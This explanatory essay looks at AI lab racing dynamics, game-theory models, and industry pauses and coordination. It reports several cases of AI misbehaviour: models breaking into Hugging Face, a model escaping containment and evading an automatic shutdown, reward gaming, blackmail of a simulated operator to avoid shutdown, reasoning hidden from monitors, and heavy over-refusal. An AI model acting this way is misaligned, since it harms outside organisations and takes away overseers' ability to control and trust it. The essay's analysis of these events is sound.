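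The timing also looks convenient, because potential investors repeatedly heard over nearly three months that Anthropic's technology was advancing almost too fast to handle. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra notes. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. By 24 November the company was on the stock market, and Mills reports that Amodei repeated his concern about the speed of development when it listed.

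Warnings can also lead to rules that keep competitors out. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can easily pay for safety reports and outside evaluators, but a small one may not be able to. A limit on progress could protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect. If fear of misuse leads governments to restrict open-weight models, the big labs will lose some of their cheapest competitors.

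Such restrictions can make people less safe. When Hugging Face tried to use an AI lab's model to defend itself, the model's safeguards interfered, so the company used an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai instead, according to Fortune. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident showed that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. He also has a commercial interest in openness, since his company hosts open models.

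The best reply is that many of these warnings harm the people or companies that give them and make the companies look bad. Few businesses advertise by saying that their product might kill everyone. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed its Astra model and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) asked whether the company had exaggerated, but a break-in at another company would be a strange thing to boast about. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence also makes the company look bad, and Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. Amodei and Olah were also writing about AI accidents before they had a company to promote.

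Anthropic has also played down the acceleration it supposedly wants to advertise. In its public risk report in August, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

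Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. But its safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling, which gave the company a reason to keep the figure below two. A company that wanted to impress investors would have rounded up, whereas this is the opposite of the bias critics usually accuse Anthropic of.

A warning can be true even if it helps the company that makes it. The factor of two came from METR, which is a non-profit but depended on Anthropic for its data. Commercial interest probably explains which warnings companies promote, and when, better than it explains why their researchers believe them.

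Anthropic's listing may provide more evidence. Employees usually can't sell their shares until several months after a listing. If many of them become more outspoken after selling, they were probably holding back for financial reasons. If they stop warning about AI once they have nothing to gain from a higher share price, the critics will have a stronger case.

### Why worried people stay

Staff who believe these warnings but keep building AI usually argue that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever they do. They would therefore rather have careful developers lead, because those developers can study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, and because governments and competitors pay attention to the leaders. Ruth, the invented engineer, could reason the same way about her own job. If she quits, her company may replace her with someone who trains models almost as well and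 worries less.

A careful developer can contribute by sharing information with outside evaluators. Anthropic gave METR "unprecedented access to internal data" for its assessment, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, and outsiders would have struggled to measure the acceleration without it.

But the same assessment supports the main objection, that careful developers intensify the race. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, even though Amodei wants a slowdown. To stay at the front, a careful developer has to keep up with its competitors, which then have to keep up with it. When worried people start a lab because they think somebody will build powerful AI anyway, they also make that outcome more likely. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight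 to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety. Both companies are now formidable competitors to Google.

Ruth's argument about being replaced works better for one person than for a hundred. If a hundred engineers left together, their company would struggle to replace them, because few people know how to train frontier models. How much she adds to the race also depends on her job. A safety researcher probably adds less than someone who makes training more efficient, but safety work can also speed it up. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, partly as a way to align AI. The technique later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

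The case for staying is strongest if worried employees can change what their company does. The two at OpenAI who warned about monitoring tried, but executives chose to keep to the release schedule. OpenAI delayed Astra only after its models had attacked other organisations. Staff with high salaries and interesting work also have reasons to find the argument for staying convincing, even if it is wrong. Having a careful developer at the frontier does little for safety unless the company is willing to give up that position when continuing becomes too dangerous.

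## Why does a worried company not slow down alone?

If a company gives up its place at the frontier, a competitor may take it. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development "would likely be a good thing" if the world could do it effectively. But it added that without global coordination, companies would have to make difficult decisions about safety under competitive pressure. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), from the Internet Governance Project, a research group sceptical of a pause, quotes the passage. Game theory helps show when this pressure makes racing a company's best choice whatever its competitors do, and when the company would slow down if it trusted them to do the same.

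### Two versions of the race

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, must each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will choose. Each outcome has a score for how good it is for a company, counting money, safety and anything else its leaders care about. Each company scores 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 0, and the company that races scores 4 in the first version of the game.

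| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder slows** | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 0, Birch 4 |
| **Alder races** | Alder 4, Birch 0 | Alder 1, Birch 1 |

If Birch slows, Alder gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Alder should race because it gets one more point either way. The same is true for Birch, so they both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't help unless somebody can enforce it, because each company does best by breaking the promise while the other keeps it.

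In the second version, a company that races alone gets only 2.

| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder slows** | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 0, Birch 2 |
| **Alder races** | Alder 2, Birch 0 | Alder 1, Birch 1 |

Now Alder wants to do whatever Birch does. Let *p* be the probability, in Alder's view, that Birch will slow down. On average, slowing gives Alder 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*, and racing gives it 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Slowing is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means that *p* must be above one half. At 60%, for example, slowing is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. At 40%, slowing is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. (In the first version, racing gives 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than 3*p*.)

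This second version is an assurance game, which has two stable outcomes. Either both companies slow down or both race. Two companies that sincerely prefer a joint slowdown may keep racing for years because neither expects the other to stop. Companies would race in a prisoner's dilemma too, so outsiders can't tell from the racing alone whether "we would slow down if they did" is a lie.

The confidence Alder needs in Birch rises quickly with the reward for racing alone. If that reward is 2.5, Alder must think Birch is at least two-thirds likely to slow down. At 2.9, it must be about 91% sure. At 3 or more, slowing down is not the better choice even if Alder is certain that Birch will.

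### Which game companies think they are in

The reward for racing alone depends on how dangerous a company thinks AI is. Suppose Alder's leaders value being the only company with very powerful AI at 5 if the AI stays under control and at 0 if it causes a disaster. If they put the chance of disaster at 20%, racing alone is worth 4 and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 60%, it is worth 2 and they are in an assurance game. The game changes at 40%, where racing alone is worth 3.

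How bad they think a disaster would be matters as much as how likely they think it is. If they value a disaster at −10 instead of 0, the change comes at about 13%. Two companies could therefore agree on the odds and still play different games. (These sums leave the other payoffs alone. A higher risk would presumably also make mutual racing worse, which would strengthen the case for slowing.)

A company's leaders may also fear that a less careful rival would win if they slowed down alone. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said his colleagues there believed that no rival would be as responsible. People who believe this have a reason to race even if others slow down, because they want the most careful company in charge. They can therefore be terrified of AI and still face a prisoner's dilemma. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about countries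 when he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

A company is more likely to see the race as an assurance game if it thinks dangerous AI would be a disaster for the winner too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to hold this view. In a passage Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that an all-out race looks "absurd" to anyone who has really grasped the stakes.

Neither table describes people with more extreme views. IGP disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful AI, and a company that agreed with IGP might see little benefit in a joint slowdown. At the other extreme, a company that thought racing would almost certainly end in disaster should stop whatever its rivals did. Amodei accepts this in principle. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic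 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

### How much safety a race leaves room for

Real companies can also choose something between racing and slowing down. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who study threats to human survival, modelled a race in which each team decides how careful to be.

Every team in the model has a capability, *c*, which is a matter of luck, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first very powerful AI. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins,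 and if *e* is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and each knows both numbers. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the weaker team can win by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.2. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − 0.2, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. The weaker team therefore gains from cutting safety whenever *s* is greater than 0.2 divided by *e*, so the leader chooses no higher level than that. With an enmity (*e*) of 0.25, the leader chooses 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. The chance rises to 60% with an enmity of 0.5, where the leader chooses 0.4, and to 80% with an enmity of 1.

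A team with a bigger lead can take more safety precautions, and adding teams usually shrinks the lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the next is one-third with two teams, but only one-sixth with five. However, a third team can slightly reduce the risk when enmity is low and each team knows only its own capability, because the best of three teams is usually stronger than the best of two and can take more precautions.

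In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, information about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that range from 0 to 3. If neither team knows either team's capability, there is no chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own, the average chance is about 15%. If both capabilities are public, it is about 30%.

The reason is that a team that knows nothing has little to gain from carelessness. Lowering its safety level from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning only from 50% to about 53%, and creates a 10% chance of disaster if it wins. If the team instead knows that its rival is just behind, a small cut in safety could decide the race. At a gap of 0.1, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. Public information is harmless when it reveals a gap of more than 1 in this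 example, but the added danger in close races outweighs that benefit.

This result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that one team wins everything and that teams can gain ground only by being less careful. It also assumes that they choose once, can't make a deal and can't watch each other's precautions. The information in the model is about capability, not safety. Publishing capability information such as pretraining loss could make a close race worse unless companies also agreed on a limit. Evidence that a rival really has slowed down would have the opposite effect in an assurance game, because it would raise *p*.

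Another weakness of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model is that a losing team's carelessness does no harm in it. In July 2026, before any company had won the race, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI suffered for it. A company therefore has more selfish reasons to be careful than the race model includes.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, later modelled a race with many rounds, in which companies imitate whichever strategies have done well. In a short race, where a company can soon reach a dominant position, companies that ignore safety tend to win at society's expense. When dominance is far away, forcing everyone to be careful would, under some conditions, do more harm than good, because some risk-taking is useful. A company that expects AI to automate AI research within a year or two presumably believes it is in a short race,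 so the evidence that alarms its staff may also give it a stronger motive to hurry.

### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked with OpenAI at the time, asked what would make companies more willing to invest in safety together. They identified five factors, each of which corresponds to something in the payoff tables:

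1. High trust: each company thinks the others will probably cooperate (a higher *p*).
2. Shared upside: everyone gains a lot if they all cooperate (the 3).
3. Low exposure: a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't (the 0).
4. Low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation (the 4 or the 2).
5. Shared downside: everyone suffers if nobody cooperates (the 1).

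Small changes in these payoffs can make up for a lack of trust. In the assurance game above, raising the payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 0.5 reduces how likely Alder must think Birch is to slow down, from one half to one third, before Alder will do the same. Lowering the payoff for mutual racing from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect. Alder could therefore become willing to slow down without learning anything new about Birch if, for example, a customer promised not to leave during a delay.

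Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggested correcting false beliefs about the race, working together on safety research, opening AI development to more oversight and rewarding companies that keep to high standards. They also noted that customers, lawsuits and regulators already give companies reasons to make safe products, but that these reasons may be too weak for AI. The harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a company can't pay compensation for a large enough disaster.

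### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed down alone twice in 2026, so doing so can't always be as bad for a company as the tables suggest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the first pause, which the company announced on 18 August. One was the Hugging Face break-in. The other was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in OpenAI's safety policy.

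Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It did not announce a pause in pretraining.

OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures for either. It did say that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for the extra computing power. The monitoring may eventually cost more than the two-week pause because it is ongoing.

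Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios. But OpenAI slowed down with no public sign that its closest rival would do the same, which neither payoff table predicts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the whole field would need shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

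One explanation for the pause is that carrying on would also have hurt OpenAI, by driving away more staff. Several senior people had recently left, including its head of ethics and its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, worried staff can make racing less attractive to their employer without organising a protest or signing anything, because they are hard to replace.

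Anthropic had been slowing some of its own work. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and software in which a model trains) for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then, though some environments were still awaiting human review. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described this as a pause in training unreleased models, which sounds broader than what Anthropic reported.

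The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, but Anthropic's couldn't have reassured OpenAI because Anthropic had not announced it. A secret pause may stop a company's own models from causing harm, but it doesn't help convince a rival that slowing down is safe.

Anthropic had also slowed parts of its work before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. Companies can take measures like these without their rivals' cooperation because the measures serve their own interests, since faulty environments produce worse models and weak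 security makes theft easier.

Nolan reported that some people in the industry credited the letter *Pacing the Frontier* with the summer's pauses. Roon, the OpenAI employee who signed it, called the pauses a possible success for the letter but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, one of the groups behind the letter. He told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

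OpenAI's second pause was also a reaction to an incident. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the company's internet filters and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it by hand.

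This pause was broader than the first, covering the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and any use of them with tools. OpenAI also abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one. While the pause was in force, OpenAI put off sales as well as research by delaying the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying this version "didn't quite meet the bar".

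OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company's models, when told to attack its defences, escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. OpenAI deserves credit for testing its defences, but it had resumed training within a week of announcing the pause, which was probably too little time to make the system secure.

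OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops and new problems appear, according to a statement quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, staff would need evidence to continue a run, rather than continuing by default until an emergency, as they did in August and September. OpenAI calls full safety cases, the most rigorous form of this documentation, an aspiration.

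Both pauses fit Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model better than the payoff tables. A company that is three months ahead of its nearest competitor can stop for two weeks and still be ahead. OpenAI may also have lost less by pausing than it seemed to. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that between the two pauses the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. It may have been able to use some of the chips freed by a pause in training to serve customers. At about the same time, Altman told staff that he had discussed, or wanted to discuss, a voluntary pause with rival labs, which suggests that he didn't want OpenAI to make a longer pause alone.

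### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay was not a response to an incident. Ortutay reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment and "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He could delay the run again if he is not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

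Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to safety and security projects. That makes the delay more convincing, because if the same people had spent the six weeks preparing a better training run, Anthropic could have made up much of the lost time in the new year.

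Six weeks may sound short, but it costs more than it used to. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were in 2024 and 2025, a six-week delay now gives up roughly as much progress as a 12-week delay did then. (The cost would be smaller if work on existing models continued at full speed.)

Anthropic's prospectus had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus also described a pretraining delay of more than a month to protect a model from theft. This may be the six-week delay that Amodei later announced, or an earlier one. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November, before Amodei's announcement. It therefore no longer had to worry about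 putting off buyers for those shares, though its executives still have to think about the share price.

Anthropic once delayed a model on its own, but this did not bring about a general slowdown. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Amodei recalled that the company had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure about the model's safety and did not want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and started the race anyway. Amodei said that the delay "had real commercial consequences". They were not permanent, since Anthropic has become one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, so a payoff of 0 for slowing alone is probably too pessimistic for a delay of a few months.

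Amodei doesn't propose to go much further alone. In the November essay, he called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for laws that would block his company and its rivals from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety had kept up.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Several companies promised in advance to pause development if a model gained a worrying ability before the right safeguards were ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the elements that such policies share. In a prisoner's dilemma, this is a promise to accept a payoff of 0 if nobody else stops, and some companies have left themselves ways to avoid keeping it.

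OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards for a model with Critical capabilities even during development, although OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of their internal safety group. The April 2025 version also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

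Google DeepMind has kept a broader exception. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* says that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. Anthropic's earlier policy had a clause much like OpenAI's. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy and dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready, even if competitors continued. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were moving so fast.

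In an assurance game, a conditional promise is reasonable and may even be better than an unconditional one. If Alder will slow down only as long as Birch does, Birch knows cheating won't keep it ahead for long. But Birch needs to see what Alder is doing, and Alder's promise has to begin with slowing down. If each company promises only to slow down after the other does, both can keep racing without breaking their promises.

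OpenAI's clause also allows the least careful developer to lower everyone's standards. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 10 and OpenAI's scored 8. If a rival released an equally dangerous model with safeguards that scored 2, and OpenAI judged the extra risk of lowering its own to be small, it could go down to 3 and still be more protective than the rival.

That judgement is easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already get help with an attack from one company's model, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. But each model that might escape adds a separate risk. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of escaping disastrously, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%, so the second company nearly doubles the risk by following the first.

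## What could rival companies agree among themselves?

Rival AI companies already cooperate on safety, mostly in ways that require little sacrifice. They warn each other about attacks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, but no two companies have publicly agreed to limit what they train. Such a limit would require far more sacrifice, and it could be illegal, because an agreement between competitors to slow down looks a lot like a cartel.

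### Sharing warnings

The main channel for warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and vulnerabilities in models. If Alder, one of the two invented companies, finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it can warn Birch, which can check whether the same prompt works on its own model.

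Alder loses almost nothing by sending that warning, and it also benefits, since a disaster involving Birch's model would probably bring bad publicity and new rules for both companies. Alder has more to lose by telling Birch about a worrying capability, because Birch would learn what Alder's unreleased model can do, and perhaps that a particular training method works.

Members keep these exchanges confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works. The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt it, because the public learned of the early warning signs at OpenAI, and of similar break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, only after the Hugging Face attack. The companies may have told each other privately. But the Forum's members are large developers, so even full sharing among them would not have warned Hugging Face. The agreement also didn't cover xAI or any Chinese developer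 when the six companies signed it.

### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some outer safeguards switched off. Anthropic used simulated situations to test whether four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) would flatter users, help with crimes, try to preserve themselves or undermine human oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 would follow a developer's rules when a user tried to override them, resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), invent facts or scheme.

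The companies published the results in August. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, and gave detailed assistance with biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but got more of them wrong. The Claude models were also easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

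A rival makes a good tester because it has no reason to overlook faults. But these models were already on sale, so the tests couldn't have stopped a dangerous release. Anthropic also warned against precise comparisons, partly because its researchers knew their own models much better than OpenAI's. The two companies also kept competing. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's technical staff of breaking its terms of service, though it said it would keep access open for safety testing.

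Testing a rival's model before release would be more useful but also a greater burden on the developer, which would have to show a competitor its best work and might have to wait weeks for the results. No frontier company appears to have let a rival do this.

### Joint papers and common standards

Staff at rival companies have written safety papers together for years. The 2016 paper on AI accidents that Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote had authors at Google and OpenAI. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar tricks, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Companies can share this kind of work fairly freely because it reveals little about how to make a model more capable.

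A joint paper doesn't commit the researchers' employers to anything, however. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several of the same companies wrote that reading a model's step-by-step reasoning was a valuable but fragile way to catch bad behaviour. They asked developers to measure whether this still worked and to consider the results when deciding how to train models. Sixteen months later, researchers told Axios that the most advanced models at OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes hid their reasoning.

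Common standards are more demanding, because they require a company to do something it might otherwise skip. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety policies that define which risks are intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. On paper, competitors had already promised to stop, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. Anthropic has since withdrawn a similar promise of its own.

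In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety practices, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026). The accord is voluntary. When a reporter asked President Trump whether it was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

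### Amodei's plan for limiting progress

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call on companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI's growing ability to build better AI had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

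In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying the risks of the models of the time was like learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study those faults directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

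His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

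Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

He did not say how much companies should slow down, but his hope of an extra year or two gives a rough idea. If models would reach a critical level in two years at the current speed, companies would have to slow down by a third to gain one year and by half to gain two. If the critical level were only one year away, they would have to halve their speed to gain one year. An agreement on limits would therefore have to start early or be very strict.

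*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the other leading labs responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, was more careful, writing that the direction was correct but "the details need working through". According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too.

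These replies helped make it common knowledge that the heads of four competing labs favoured slower progress, but they didn't show that any of the four would accept a particular limit. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, each company would praise a joint slowdown, because it does better if the others believe the praise and slow down.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed three days after the essay appeared that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together for several weeks. The companies have not published any agreement on limits.

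Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, returned to the subject on 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and favoured limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and valued commercial competition, which they said drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

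But Altman and Brockman didn't say what the threshold would be or who would enforce it. AI already does some tasks better than any person and others worse, so a limit "relative to people" needs at least a list of tasks and a way to measure them. Without those, two companies could endorse the principle and still disagree about whether a new model exceeds the limit. Amodei was more specific about enforcement that month, when he asked for laws that would bind his company and its rivals.

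### A joint pause

No group of frontier companies has agreed to pause together. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI has never publicly invoked that promise. Each company tends to think itself the most careful, so it's hard to see when one would invoke such a promise.

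The most detailed plan for a joint pause comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Suppose a company called Alder tests a new model and finds that it can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under their plan, Alder pauses work on the model and notifies its rival Birch, which pauses work on similar models. The companies investigate the problem, develop safeguards, and resume work once their models meet an agreed standard.

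Birch has to stop even though its own model hasn't failed a test, so it gives up much more than it would by sharing a warning. It would want to know what counts as a "similar" model and who decides. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in an assurance game would promise that too, but nobody has yet offered Anthropic a pause on those terms.

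### Should the industry police itself?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has written for years about technology executives' manifestos, objects to letting the companies decide. He accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race, and that Anthropic could revise the plan whenever it became inconvenient. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

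Karpf is particularly sceptical of evaluators invited in by companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it. He argues that an evaluator working in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of an Anthropic salary would eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement would be more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it approved before the company collapsed in 2001.

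Lina Khan said much the same about the White House accord. Under President Biden, she led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities. She told ABC News that social media companies had also offered to police themselves a decade earlier, and that repeating that approach would be "an enormous mistake".

The companies answer that they have asked for rules as well as making promises. Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and Altman welcomed a federal framework for safety standards. This rebuts Karpf's broader claim that Amodei simply wants the industry to regulate itself, but not his point about enforcement, because Anthropic can still withdraw a commitment that no law requires.

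David Sacks, a former Trump official, has made the opposite criticism. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, saying that otherwise their proposals were just a bid for regulatory capture. But if they acted without the government, they would face Karpf's objection that they were policing themselves. Acting together without the government also exposes them to lawsuits.

### Why competition law distrusts a joint slowdown

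Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, stops companies from profiting by agreeing not to compete. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each sell a chatbot subscription for $20 a month. If either company's model falls behind, its customers leave for the other, so both keep improving their models. If they agree to release nothing better for a year, neither has to fear losing customers to the other. Both save money on training, but customers pay $20 for a worse product than they would otherwise have had, which is much like a price rise.

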